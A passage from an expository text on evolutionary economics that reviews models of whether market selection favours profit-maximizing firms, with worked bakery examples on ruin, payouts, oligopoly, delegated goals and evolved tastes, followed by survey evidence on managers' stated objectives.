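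The 99.94 per cent figure depends on how the first investor divides his money between two firms that he expects to do equally well. Blume and Easley chose that rule, and they say that other rules of the same kind would let him win from any starting point. So the example shows that bad firms can survive on bad investors' money, but not how often they do. An investor whose forecasts were correct no matter what everyone else did would also win in their examples. Blume and Easley doubt that such investors exist, because they would have to predict everyone else's mistakes.

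Their later survey describes markets where correct forecasts do win. Suppose investors can trade a contract for every possible event and are equally patient. Each investor trades away wealth in the futures he thinks impossible for more wealth in the futures he expects, so whoever is right ends up with everything. This result can fail when some contracts are missing. Optimists may bid the price of an asset so high that well-informed investors prefer to spend more now and save less, which leaves them with less wealth later.

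Competition also affects how accurately a firm must forecast to stay profitable. *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni 2008) models a monopolist that buys contracts for future deliveries of its input and may be wrong about which conditions are likely. The worse its beliefs, the lower its long-run profit, but the profit stays above zero unless the beliefs are extremely bad. If even one rival with accurate beliefs enters, the monopolist must forecast accurately too, or its profit will almost certainly fall to zero. Leoni assumes that rivals can enter only at the start and never leave, so we can learn little from the model about how long a badly informed monopolist would remain alone.

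### Payouts and ruin

In Blume and Easley's model, a well-managed firm never has a run of bad luck. Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) adds luck and concludes, contrary to Friedman, that a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail.

Dutta and Radner's result depends on how they define profit. They first consider a firm that maximizes its expected discounted earnings. Such a firm would never pay its owners anything, because each dollar it keeps helps it survive and earn more. Since the owners would then get no return, Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected discounted value of payouts to owners. Maximizing this value is what we have been calling expected profit maximization over time.

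Each dollar that a firm keeps protects it against future losses. When the firm is close to bankruptcy, that protection is worth more than a dollar to the owner. As the reserve grows, each additional dollar adds less protection, while the owner still prefers to be paid sooner. At some level of capital, keeping another dollar is worth exactly as much to the owner as taking it out, and the best policy is to pay out everything above that level and nothing below it. Because the firm's capital never stays above that level, a long enough run of losses will ruin it, and such a run is certain to come given unlimited time.

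Suppose Victor and Ines each own a bakery with $50,000 in capital. Victor wants profit for its own sake, while Ines wants a bakery that will employ her sons. Each quarter, a bakery gains $10,000 with probability 0.6 or loses $10,000 with probability 0.4, and it closes when its capital reaches zero. Victor keeps at most $50,000 in his bakery, so whenever its capital reaches $60,000, he pays himself $10,000.

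The chance that his capital gets from 5 to 6 before it falls to 0 is

(1 − (2/3)⁵) / (1 − (2/3)⁶) ≈ 0.952,

where 2/3 is the chance of a loss divided by the chance of a gain. He therefore faces about a 4.8 per cent risk of ruin before each payout. Every payout brings him back to 5 and the same risk, so on average he gets about 20 payouts, over about 18 years, and then fails.

Ines also starts with a ceiling of 5, but she pays out only every other unit that she gains above it. She keeps the others, raising the ceiling by 1 each time. At each level of capital *n*, she has to gain a unit twice without going bankrupt, once for the payout and once to move up. The chance of doing it once is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ) / (1 − (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹). Her chance of never going bankrupt is the product of the squares of these chances over all levels from 5 upwards. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves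 (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or about 75 per cent.

The ceiling of 5 is illustrative. It would be the best choice for an owner who values money 2.5 per cent less for each quarter she has to wait. With that discount rate, we can compare what different policies are worth to an owner at the start:

| What the bakery does with gains above its ceiling | Expected discounted payouts | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
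| Pays out all of them (Victor) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Pays out four, then keeps one | 6.9 | 49% |
| Pays out one, then keeps one (Ines) | 4.6 | 75% |
| Keeps all of them | 0 | 87% |

A baker who keeps one gain in five gives up less than a tenth of the value of Victor's policy and has about an even chance of staying in business forever.

Dutta and Radner prove their theorem for a more general firm, whose earnings vary continuously and which chooses among projects with different averages and variances. The main conditions are that every project is risky and that returns diminish as the firm grows. The maximizer accepts more risk as it gets richer. Near bankruptcy it chooses the project with the highest average relative to its variance, as a firm that cared only about survival would. At the ceiling it chooses the project with the highest average, whatever the variance.

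A firm can survive with a simple policy, such as paying out a constant amount *w* each period. If its earnings have mean *m* and variance *s* per period, it starts with capital *y*, and *w* is less than *m*, its chance of surviving forever is 1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*). With the averages from the bakery example (*m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.96), a firm that starts with 5 and pays out 0.1 per quarter has about a 65 per cent chance.

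Firms like Ines's might still never open if investors funded only firms like Victor's. Suppose each bakery has to raise its 5 from investors, who can get $1.30 of expected discounted payouts elsewhere for every dollar they invest. A bakery then has to promise them 6.5. Victor and the baker who keeps one gain in five can do this, but Ines cannot and would have to use her own savings. If investors could get $1.50 elsewhere, only Victor would find investors.

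Dutta and Radner think the first situation is the normal one. Firms differ in how productive they are, and the market return depends on the least productive firm that still gets funding. Entrepreneurs with better projects can pay that return and may use what is left over to make the firm safer. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur imitates the maximizer but leaves his own share of the payouts in the firm as a reserve, which gives the firm some chance of surviving forever. If similar groups of new firms open every year, maximizers fail about as fast as new ones arrive, while the number of firms that survive forever keeps growing, so the maximizers' share of all firms falls towards zero.

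### Refinancing, takeovers and the number of firms

Victor's investors could rescue him. A bakery that has run out of money through bad luck is as good a business as it was when it opened, so investors may gain by putting in more money. Dutta and Radner accept that a maximizer with cheap refinancing could survive by being rescued repeatedly. They reply that if each rescue costs more than the last, the owners will eventually prefer to close. Costs could plausibly keep rising for a firm whose lenders grow wary, but nothing in the theorem implies that they will.

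Ines's growing reserve would instead expose her to a takeover. At some point a buyer could take control of the bakery, pay out the spare cash and run it as Victor does. Dutta and Radner concede that this threat could partly limit how much a firm accumulates, but only partly, because a takeover is expensive and may drive away the people who know how the business works. They also admit that their conclusion would fail if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because competition for funds would then force every entrepreneur to maximize profit. Any delay in copying leaves some room for other goals.

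The theorem also leaves open how soon the maximizers fail. An owner who discounts by only 1 per cent a quarter would set her ceiling at 9, and a bakery that started with 9 would last about 129 years on average. Few trades stay the same for that long, so the certainty of ruin may matter little in practice to patient owners.

A more serious objection is that a kind of firm can persist after individual firms fail. Victor's bakery fails after about 20 payouts, and each new bakery needs a capital of 5. If he put all his payouts into new bakeries with the same policy, the average bakery would fund almost four others before it closed. Mortal firms could then spread quickly, as mortal animals do. They cannot do so in Dutta and Radner's model, because the number of new firms of each kind does not depend on how well earlier firms of that kind did.

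Counting wealth instead of agents can also change who wins, as it did with the bakeries that opened a second shop. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which agents who maximize their chance of survival compete with agents who maximize expected profit. The survival maximizers always make up more than half of the population, but the profit maximizers always hold at least half of the wealth. Either share can come close to 100%.

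But wealth does not always go to whoever has the highest *expected* profit. Suppose a venture doubles an investor's stake with probability 0.6 each year and otherwise loses it. An investor maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything every year. Out of 1,000 people who do this, about six have any money after ten years. Each of the six has 1,024 times what she started with, so the 1,000 are still richer on average than when they began. After 20 years, probably none of them has anything left. If an investor instead stakes a fifth of her money each year, her wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent a year, or about 22 per cent over ten years.

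Staking a fifth is an example of the *Kelly rule*, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth when the odds are fixed. In 1992, Blume and Easley extended the idea to markets where investors' own trades set the prices. They report in their survey that if one investor's rule gives her share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, she eventually owns everything. One such rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to divide the savings among assets that each pay in one possible event, in proportion to the true probabilities of those events. Some rational investors do not follow such a rule because they have other attitudes to risk, and they can lose out to investors whose behavior does not fit the pursuit of any consistent goal.

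### Relative profit with few rivals

When a market has only a few firms, one firm can affect how much the others earn. In 1989 the economist Mark Schaffer showed that a firm with market power may do better under selection by giving up some profit, if this costs its rivals even more.

Suppose two firms can make a good at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Each is then maximizing its profit given the other's output. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2, so that firm earns 12 and its rival earns 8. It has reduced its own profit by a quarter and its rival's by half. If investors, imitators or new branches follow whichever firm earns more, the output of 6 spreads.

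Once both firms make 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. A firm that wanted profit would cut its output to 3, which would raise the price to 3 and earn it 9, the most it could get while its rival still made 6. But the rival would earn 18, so selection would favour the rival. A firm that raised its output to 7 would also fall behind. The price would be −1, as if the firms had to pay someone to take the surplus away, so that firm would lose 7 and its rival only 6. In general, the difference between the two firms' profits is the price multiplied by the difference between their outputs, so the larger producer is ahead when the price is positive and behind when it is negative. An output of 6 each is therefore the only point from which neither firm can get ahead by making more or less.

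Economists call an output of 6 each the *Walrasian* outcome, where each firm produces as if it could not affect the price and the price falls to the cost of one more unit. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) describes a process that leads there. Firms tend to copy the most successful output and occasionally experiment with another. If experiments are rare enough, all firms produce the Walrasian output almost all the time. In the example, a single experiment is enough to reach it, because a firm that moves from 4 to 6 earns more than its rival, which then copies it. Leaving takes two experiments at about the same time, because a firm that moves away from 6 alone earns less than its rival and soon returns to 6 by copying it. If each experiment happens about once in 1,000 periods, two coincide only about once in a million.

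*The evolution of Walrasian behavior in oligopolies* (2000) proves more generally that the outputs which resist invasion in this way are the Walrasian ones. In *From Walrasian oligopolies to natural monopoly* (1997), Alós Ferrer, Ania Martínez and Vega-Redondo let firms learn from their own experience as well as from others, and the price still settles at marginal cost for any fixed group of two or more firms.

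The result is more fragile when firms differ. According to *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008), the slightest difference in fixed costs destroys the prediction in theory, although the prediction still described behaviour well in laboratory markets. Suppose both firms make 6 units, and one pays 0.02 more in rent. If the firm with the lower rent cuts its output to 5.9, the price rises to 0.1 and it earns 0.59. Its rival takes in 0.60 but keeps 0.58 after the extra rent, so it copies the smaller output. Steps like this can move the firms away from the Walrasian outcome, because the rival mistakes an advantage from lower rent for an advantage from lower output.

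The example also assumes that firms compete only with each other. If both bakeries in a town earn nothing, they do equally well, but worse than a pair in the next town that earns 16 each. If capital moves between towns, the second pair will grow. If each bakery had even a small overhead, both would lose money at 6 and eventually close. Selection for relative profit is therefore most likely where firms copy their local rivals and have enough money to survive low profits.

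The advantage of trying to beat rivals, rather than seeking the most profit, also shrinks as the number of rivals grows. With the same demand and no costs, *n* firms that each maximize profit given the others' output arrive at a price of 12/(*n* + 1), which is 4 with two firms, 1 with eleven and 0.1 with 119. With two firms, the one that seeks the most profit earns less than a rival that tries to beat it, but in a crowded market the two kinds of firm do almost the same thing.

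### Profit as a proxy for survival

Whether Victor aims at the selection criterion therefore depends on his market. If profitable bakeries reinvest everything and prices stay fixed, a goal of high earnings is close to what selection rewards. If the criterion is survival, profit is a proxy goal. Firms that earn more usually last longer, but a firm whose final goal is payouts to its owners will sometimes pay out money it needs to survive the next run of losses. Ines cares about profit only because she wants to keep the bakery open, so she has a reason to keep that money in the business.

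## Mathematical models of which goals are selected

In the last section's models, Victor and Ines followed fixed policies. But people with goals change their policies when conditions change, so economists have also built models with two levels. On the lower level, each agent does whatever best serves its goal, given what it knows and what it expects others to do. On the upper level, the results determine which goals become more common. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method in 1992 to explain why people return favours and injuries even when doing so leaves them worse off. Economists call it the *indirect evolutionary approach*, because selection changes what agents do only by changing their goals.

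Economists call the selection criterion in these models the agent's *material payoff*. The agent's goal can be the material payoff or anything else. Agents that want only the material payoff may not get the most of it. An agent's goal can change how its rivals behave, and an agent that misunderstands the world may make more profit or have more offspring if it wants something else.

### Goals that rivals can see

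Consider again the two firms that make a good at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. When both seek profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Suppose Rosa runs one of them and loves being big, so each unit she sells is worth 3 more to her than the money it brings in. Her rival wants only profit and knows this about her. He expects her to produce a lot whatever he does, so he cuts his output to 3, and she makes 6. The price is 3, so her rival earns 9 and Rosa earns 18, which is more than the 16 she would earn if she wanted only profit.

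An owner who wanted only profit couldn't earn the 18 by announcing that he would make 6. If his rival believed him and made 3, the owner's most profitable output would be 4.5, which would earn him 20.25. The rival can work this out, so he has no reason to believe the announcement. He does believe Rosa, because her love of size makes her prefer to make 6 when he makes 3.

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel 2002) proves that examples like Rosa's are the normal case when rivals can see each other's goals. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias added to the material payoff, a player earns more with some amount of the bias than with none. So if goals that earn more also spread faster, the population never settles on players who want only the material payoff. The paper presents this result as an objection to Alchian's and Friedman's argument that selection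 justifies assuming profit maximization.

The proof compares two effects of a small bias. Suppose Rosa values each unit at 0.1 more than its price. If her rival kept making 4, she would make 4.05 and earn 15.9975, so the bias would cost her 0.0025. But her rival responds by cutting his output to about 3.97, and she earns about 16.13. Halving the bias would cut the cost to a quarter, but the benefit from the rival's response would fall only by about half. A small enough bias in the right direction therefore raises profit. A bias in the other direction, such as a slight dislike of selling, would lower it.

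The theorem assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions, that payoffs change smoothly with those actions, and that nobody's best action is at the edge of the range. It also assumes that each player does the best it can for its own goal, given what the others do. The theorem doesn't cover games with only a few possible actions, although similar results hold in some of them. It shows that material payoff alone will not take over as a goal, but not which goals will spread.

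Heifetz and colleagues work out which goal the population ends up with for firms like Rosa's. If the firms' goods are almost perfect substitutes, every firm ends up valuing each unit at about 2.4 more than its price. This bias is smaller when the firms affect each other less. If a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price by half as much as the firm's own extra unit does, the bias settles at about 0.63. If it lowers the price by a tenth as much, the bias settles at about 0.03. If the firms do not affect each other at all, selection leaves only firms that aim at profit.

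### Owners who want profit and managers who do not

Victor doesn't love size, but he could hire someone who does, or write a contract that makes a manager act as if she did. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers published a model of it in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Steven Sklivas published others in 1987.

In these models, each owner first chooses how to reward his manager. The managers then learn each other's contracts and choose outputs or prices. Suppose Victor's contract scores his manager on profit plus 3 for each unit sold. If his rival's manager is told only to maximize profit, Victor's manager produces 6 units and Victor earns 18. He need not lose this gain in higher wages. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, let owners pay a fixed amount plus a share of the manager's score. The owner can set the fixed amount so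 that the manager's expected total pay is just enough for her to accept the job.

His rival can do the same. If both owners choose their contracts knowing this, each ends up crediting his manager with 2.4 a unit. Each firm then makes 4.8, the price falls to 2.4, and each owner earns 11.52. The table shows what an owner earns if these are the only two contracts available:

| | Rival's manager seeks profit | Rival's manager also gets credit for sales |
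|---|---|---|
| Own manager seeks profit | 16.00 | 10.24 |
| Own manager also gets credit for sales | 17.92 | 11.52 |

An owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the rival does. Both owners would earn more if neither did so, but an owner who alone went back to rewarding only profit would see earnings fall from 11.52 to 10.24. The credit of 2.4 equals the bias that selection leads to in the model by Heifetz and his colleagues. In that model the bias spreads because firms that have it earn more, while here each owner works out the credit in advance.

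Fershtman and Judd's own contract rewards a mixture of profit and sales revenue. It would change nothing in the example above, where there are no costs and revenue therefore equals profit. Suppose instead that each unit costs 4 to make and the price is 16 minus total output. Each owner then gives profit a weight of 0.4 and revenue a weight of 0.6. The manager acts as if a unit cost 1.60, and again each firm makes 4.8 units and its owner earns 11.52.

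The best goal for a manager also depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that if firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices, owners will discourage sales. Suppose two bakeries have no costs, and each sells 12 loaves, minus twice its own price in dollars, plus its rival's price. Managers who seek profit charge $4, and their owners earn $32 each. If each manager's contract instead subtracts about 55 cents per loaf sold from the profit she is judged on, both managers charge about $4.36 and both owners earn about $33.32. A manager penalized for sales keeps her price high, which makes it profitable for her rival to charge more too, so this time both owners gain and customers pay more.

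Victor could avoid all this by ordering his manager to make 6. Fershtman and Judd accept that their argument would be unconvincing if owners knew everything in advance, because the owners could then write an output or a price into the contract. In their model, owners don't know demand or production costs in advance, but managers learn them before acting. Unlike a fixed order, a goal lets the manager adjust to what she learns.

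Rivals must also trust that the contract they see is the real one. Once the rival has committed to making 3, Victor would gain by secretly telling his manager to ignore sales and make 4.5. A rival who suspected this would not cut his output. Fershtman and Judd reply that contracts change rarely and that managers would eventually learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. That seems reasonable for a pay scheme that lasts for years, but less so for one the owner can change with a phone call.

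Victor still wants profit for its own sake, and he rewards sales as a means to it. The manager's goal is a proxy, which Victor chose because it differs from profit. If we looked only at how the firm sets its output, we would conclude that it does not maximize profit. We would have to look at how Victor chose the contract to see that profit determines the firm's other goals.

### When goals are hidden

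Rosa's love of size raises her profit only if her rival knows about it. Suppose thousands of firms meet in random pairs, nobody can tell what a rival wants, and almost everyone seeks profit. Rosa's rival therefore produces 4 units, as he would against anyone else. She produces 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and she earns 13.75 instead of the 16 she would earn by producing 4.

Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, published general versions of this argument in 2001. In a large population with random matching, one agent's hidden goal cannot change how others treat it, because they respond to the goals that are common in the population. The agent therefore does best by choosing whatever gives the highest material payoff against their behaviour. An agent that wants only the material payoff, and correctly anticipates that behaviour, will make this choice.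 Any other goal either leads to the same choice or lowers the agent's material payoff.

Goals that lead to the same choice survive equally well, as Marta's habit and Victor's calculation did while flour was cheap. Ely and Yilankaya show that agents in a stable population behave as they would in a *Nash equilibrium* of the game for material payoffs, in which nobody could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action. Many different goals that produce this behaviour may survive selection.

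A large population also matters. If there are only two firms and they copy each other, selection rewards relative profit, as in Schaffer's example, even if neither firm can see the other's goal.

Real firms probably know something about what their rivals want. Heifetz and his colleagues let firms see each other's goals in only some of their meetings. When their products are almost perfect substitutes, the bias towards size settles at 2.4 if goals are always visible, at about 1.26 if they are visible half the time, and at about 0.26 if they are visible one time in ten. The bias disappears only if goals are never visible.

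In another version of the model, a firm can pretend to have a stronger bias toward size than it really has, at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. If exaggerating by one unit costs 1, firms have a real bias of about 1.96 and display about 2.45. If it costs only 0.1, the real bias falls to about 0.74 and the display rises to about 2.58. When pretending costs less, firms' real goals are therefore closer to profit, but the firms look more aggressive. If pretending cost nothing, rivals would ignore the display.

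### Recognition and imitation

The result that firms settle on a bias of 2.4 also depends on which goals the model allows. Heifetz and his colleagues allow firms to value size to different degrees, but do not allow a firm's goal to change with the kind of rival it meets. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya published a model that allows any goals, in games with a limited number of actions. They found that if players always see each other's goals, a population can be stable only if its members get the highest payoff they can all get by acting alike.

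To see why, suppose every firm produces 4.8 and earns 11.52. A new kind of firm appears that produces 4.8 when it meets an ordinary firm and 3 when it meets its own kind. It also earns 11.52 against ordinary firms, but when two of the new firms meet, the price is 6 and each earns 18, so the new kind spreads. A new kind cannot spread in this way through a population that already produces 3 and earns 18 in every meeting.

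Such flexible behaviour may be costly. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that the costs of learning and carrying out complicated strategies may affect which ones survive. In the example, firms of the new kind gain an average of only about 0.065 per meeting when they make up 1 per cent of all firms. If recognizing its own kind and keeping two policies cost a firm 0.1 per meeting, the new kind would die out before it became common enough to profit.

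Dekel and his colleagues also found that recognition can upset a population even if it is rare. Suppose all firms make 4 and earn 16, and a few new firms recognize each other with certainty in one meeting out of a hundred. If they make 3 each in those meetings and 4 in all others, they earn slightly more than everyone else. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that if every signal about a rival's goal is almost uninformative, this kind of Nash equilibrium, in which any change of action would strictly lower a player's payoff, stays stable however often players receive signals. For example, a firm that cut its output to 3 on weak evidence would usually face an ordinary rival and earn 15 instead of 16.

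### Agents that tend to meet their own kind

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that selection can favor hidden goals that differ from the material payoff if matching isn't random. For instance, relatives share traits and live near each other, so an altruist may meet more altruists than she would by chance. Biologists and economists call this *assortative matching*.

Suppose a rare kind of firm meets its own kind with probability *k* and an ordinary firm otherwise. If it makes *x* and ordinary firms make *y*, its average profit is

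*k* · *x*(12 − 2*x*) + (1 − *k*) · *x*(12 − *x* − *y*).

The first part is what the firm earns when its rival acts as it does, and the second is what it earns against an ordinary firm. A kind of firm that chose *x* to maximize this expression would have the highest average profit. Each such firm gives a weight of *k* to what it would earn if its rival did the same, and a weight of 1 − *k* to its actual profit. Alger and Weibull call an agent with such a goal *Homo moralis*, because considering what would happen if others did the same resembles Kant's test of acting only as one could want everyone to act. They prove that selection favours this goal, with exactly the weight that matches how assortative the meetings are, even when agents can't see each other's goals.

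When all firms have this goal, each makes 12/(3 + *k*). With random matching, *k* is zero and each firm makes 4, as profit seekers do. If *k* is one half, each makes about 3.43 and earns about 17.6, and if firms meet only their own kind, each makes 3 and earns 18. The goal spreads because the firms that benefit from it usually have it too, even though it looks like restraint for the rival's sake. Competing branches of the same franchise might come close to this situation, but bakeries that face whichever competitor opens nearby probably do not.

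### Agents that misunderstand the world

The models so far assume that every agent knows how its actions lead to profit. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked what goals selection would favour if agents get this wrong. They also asked why people care about food and sex if only descendants count in evolution.

In their model, someone finds an unfamiliar food. If she eats it, she survives to have children with probability *p*, and if she leaves it, with probability *q*. She doesn't know either number, so she estimates both from what she can observe. Survival is worth 1 to her, and eating is worth *y* for its own sake. She eats if *y* plus her estimate of *p* is greater than her estimate of *q*. We can ask which value of *y* makes her most likely to survive.

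If she interprets the evidence correctly, the best value is zero. She will eat exactly when the evidence suggests that eating helps her survive, and a taste for food would only lead her to eat when she shouldn't. An agent that fully understood the world would therefore do better if descendants were its only goal than if it also liked food or sex.

Suppose she sees *p* exactly, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of *q* is always one third, but her estimate of it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she cares only about survival, she survives half the time, because she often refuses good food in the false belief that she is safe without it. If she also values eating for its own sake at one third, she survives about 52.5 per cent of the time, the most that any taste for eating can achieve here. If she knew *q*, she would survive about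 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste makes up less than half of the reduction in survival caused by her ignorance.

In general, the best taste makes the agent undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. Let *D* be the true difference *p* − *q* and *d* her estimate of it. The condition is then that *D* averages zero over all cases in which *d* = −*y*.

A taste therefore has to correct the agent's mistakes in close decisions, which may differ from her average mistake. Suppose the true benefit of eating is 0.1 plus half her estimate. When she estimates 0.6, the true benefit is 0.4, so if her estimates are usually near 0.6, she usually overrates food. But when she estimates −0.1, the true benefit is 0.05, and she would wrongly leave the food. The best taste is 0.2, because the true benefit is positive whenever her estimate is above −0.2. This taste makes her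 more inclined to eat even though she usually overrates food. Overrating excellent food does no harm, since she would eat it anyway.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for selection to correct the agent's beliefs than to change her tastes. A stronger liking for carrots can spread whenever carrot eaters have more children, however complicated the reason. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a great many mutations that fit together. One person also can't learn through trial and error how particular nutrients affect births. The model represents this limit by making the agent use a single rule to interpret all her evidence, even though some of it is more reliable than the rest.

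This also explains why a taste may depend on what is in sight. A hunter may judge the dangers of a trip fairly well but badly underestimate the chance of famine next year. If he likes meat very much, he will go on trips he rightly thinks are too dangerous. If he likes it less, he will leave food he should eat. He does better if he likes meat moderately and also feels uncomfortable leaving a meal that is in front of him. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical examples, the best push towards eating is three times as strong when the food is in sight.

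Some fears may have a similar explanation. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where a snake kills one visitor in 1,000 and the rest notice nothing, and a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but a survivor of the mushroom knows to avoid it, while someone who has crossed the swamp safely will probably cross it again. Over 500 crossings, her risk of death is about 39 per cent. Selection should therefore favour a stubborn fear of dangers that people cannot learn about by surviving them.

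### Small samples and limited feelings

An agent can be rational while pursuing a goal other than offspring. In a survey of the biological basis of economic behaviour, Robson (2001) defines rationality as the extent to which an individual maximizes utility while using all available information. This definition does not specify what the utility comes from.

Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, another article from that year, gives a different reason for intermediate goals, which Samuelson and Swinkels summarize as a problem of small samples. People who move to a new place must learn by experience which foods are good for them, and someone who cared only about descendants would have very few results to learn from.

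Suppose a child has a 60 per cent chance of survival if its mother eats fish and a 50 per cent chance if she eats roots. If she has three children on each diet, more survive on fish only about 44 per cent of the time. More survive on roots about 25 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. She would often reach the wrong answer after all six children, and by then it would be too late to use the right one. If she instead likes the feeling of being well fed, she can compare the diets after every meal. She inherits the liking from her ancestors, so she knows which results to look for, and she can learn from experience how to get them in a place her ancestors never saw.

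In 2007, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assumed that happiness has a highest and a lowest level, and that people cannot tell two very similar levels apart. Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10, she can notice only differences of at least 1, and her daily harvest ranges from 0 to 1,000 berries. If happiness rises evenly with the harvest, she needs a difference of 100 berries to prefer one patch to another. In a good season, when every patch yields between 600 and 700, she would hardly care where she went.

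If the whole scale instead covered 600 to 700 berries, she could notice a difference of 10. Rayo and Becker concluded that the most useful feelings depend on how a result compares with what the person could expect in the circumstances, and that this expectation shifts when the circumstances change. A harvest of 650 berries might delight her one year and disappoint her the next. She always prefers more berries to fewer, but her happiness is a poor measure of how well she is doing by the selection criterion.

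Robson and Samuelson (2011) discuss psychologists' related distinction between *decision utility*, which describes a person's choices, and *experienced utility*, which describes how the results feel. The two can differ, so even a reliable report that someone was happier after a small success than after a large one would not show which she would choose.

### Which results apply to firms

The results about visible goals also apply outside biology. They require only that a firm's goal affects what its rivals do, which is most plausible when a few firms watch each other closely. In a market with thousands of bakeries, rivals are unlikely to learn what one baker wants, so the case that selection favors profit seekers is stronger there. Alchian's and Friedman's argument was mainly about competitive markets like this one, where the theorem by Heifetz and his colleagues weakens it little. The theorem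 is a much stronger objection to extending the argument to industries with two or three large firms.

The results of Samuelson and Swinkels apply only partly to firms. They assume that selection can change an organism's tastes much more easily than it can give the organism knowledge, but a firm can gain knowledge by hiring an accountant or reading about another firm's mistakes. A firm also gets a profit figure every quarter, while a parent has only a few children in a lifetime, so Robson's small-sample problem is usually less severe for firms. Rayo and Becker's limits do not apply to a ledger, which can record a difference of one dollar as easily as one of a million. They may still apply to the manager who reads the ledger and receives the bonus.

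But firms make mistakes about what brings them profit, and an intermediate goal can correct these as a taste does. Suppose a weekly deep clean costs a branch of the bakery chain $50 and brings in $80 by keeping customers, but branch managers believe it brings in only $30. They won't clean if head office just tells them to maximize profit, but they will if it adds a credit of $25 for each clean. The credit becomes harmful once the managers learn the truth. In a quiet branch where a clean really brings in only $30, a well-informed manager would still order it to get the credit, and the chain would lose $20 each time. The better a firm understands its own business, the less it gains from goals other than profit.

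Some decisions also give firms few results to learn from. A baker may take out only one very large loan in her life, and if it ruins her she cannot use the lesson. A strict rule against such loans could work like the fear of snakes. It would seem too cautious in most years, and managers who had never seen a bakery fail might want to drop it. But unlike most animals, the baker can study the accounts of failed bakeries, so she might be able to replace the rule with a reasonable estimate of the risk.

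All of these models represent a goal only as a ranking of outcomes, so they don't distinguish final from instrumental goals. Victor and Ines therefore count as identical whenever they rank outcomes alike.

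## What managers say and what firms write down

An economist who wants to distinguish Victor from Ines could ask them what they want or read the papers in their offices. Alchian and Friedman warned against expecting much from asking, since selection can change an industry regardless of what its owners say. Friedman compared asking them to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

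The warning holds for the predictions they wanted to defend, which were about prices, output and the make-up of industries. But what a firm represents is a fact about its procedures, so statements and documents are direct evidence about it. A woman of 85 may be wrong that porridge kept her alive, but she is a good witness on whether she eats porridge. In the same way, a finance chief is a good witness on whether the firm forecasts profit before it chooses a project.

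The finance economist John Graham raises another objection to the warning. In *Presidential Address* (2022), he points out that the as-if defence depends on successful predictions, and that the usual variables explain only about 10 per cent of the changes in a firm's level of debt over time. Friedman's claims of success were mainly about prices and output, so Graham's point doesn't refute him, but it does give corporate finance economists a good reason to ask managers what they do.

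### Surveys about prices and wages

Hall and Hitch interviewed 38 British businessmen, most of them manufacturers, for their 1939 report. Thirty said that they normally priced by full cost, and many could not estimate how their sales would respond to a different price, so they could not have calculated marginal revenue. Some thought the full-cost price was fair. Others feared that rivals would match a price cut but not a price rise, in which case changing the price either way could lose them money. A businessman with that fear may leave his price alone because he cares about profit.

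Lester wrote to 430 manufacturers in the American South and received fewer than 60 usable replies. He asked what determined how many people they employed and what they would do if wages rose. Most said demand for their products affected employment far more than wages did. They said that if wages rose, they would be more likely to look for better methods or machinery than to cut output deliberately.

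Machlup replied that an employer who tracks orders for his product is tracking part of what marginal analysis describes, because a worker's value to the firm depends on what his output sells for. He also suspected that businessmen speak of cost plus a fair profit because it sounds better than charging what the market will bear. He thought long conversations about particular decisions, real and hypothetical, would reveal more than a mailed questionnaire.

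Both surveys were about the marginal calculation, and they are fairly good evidence that many managers did not make it, but poor evidence that managers did not want profit. A full-cost price includes a profit margin, so a manager who uses one has at least a crude representation of profit.

In a study published in 1958, Robert Lanzillotti asked officials at 20 large American corporations more directly about their objectives. About half said that their main aim in pricing was a target return on investment, and the targets averaged about 14 per cent after tax. Others aimed at stable prices or a certain market share, or matched their competitors' prices. A bakery with $300,000 invested and a target of 14 per cent would look for a price that earns $42,000 a year after tax at its normal output. That is an explicit profit target, but not necessarily the highest profit the bakery could make. We can't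 tell from the interviews whether executives chose 14 per cent because they thought it was the most the market would allow or because it had satisfied shareholders the year before.

### How firms choose projects

Firms often calculate a project's *net present value* when deciding whether to invest. Suppose the baker expects a $10,000 oven to bring in $6,000 at the end of each of the next two years. Her investors could earn 9 per cent elsewhere at similar risk, a rate called the *cost of capital*.

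- First year's cash, valued today: $6,000 / 1.09 = $5,505
- Second year's cash, valued today: $6,000 / 1.09² = $5,050
- Net present value: $5,505 + $5,050 − $10,000 = $555

The textbook rule is to accept a project unless its net present value is negative. If the forecasts are right on average, buying this oven raises the expected discounted payouts to the owners by $555. A firm that uses the rule is therefore computing a version of the selection criterion, although its actual profit will depend on whether the oven breaks.

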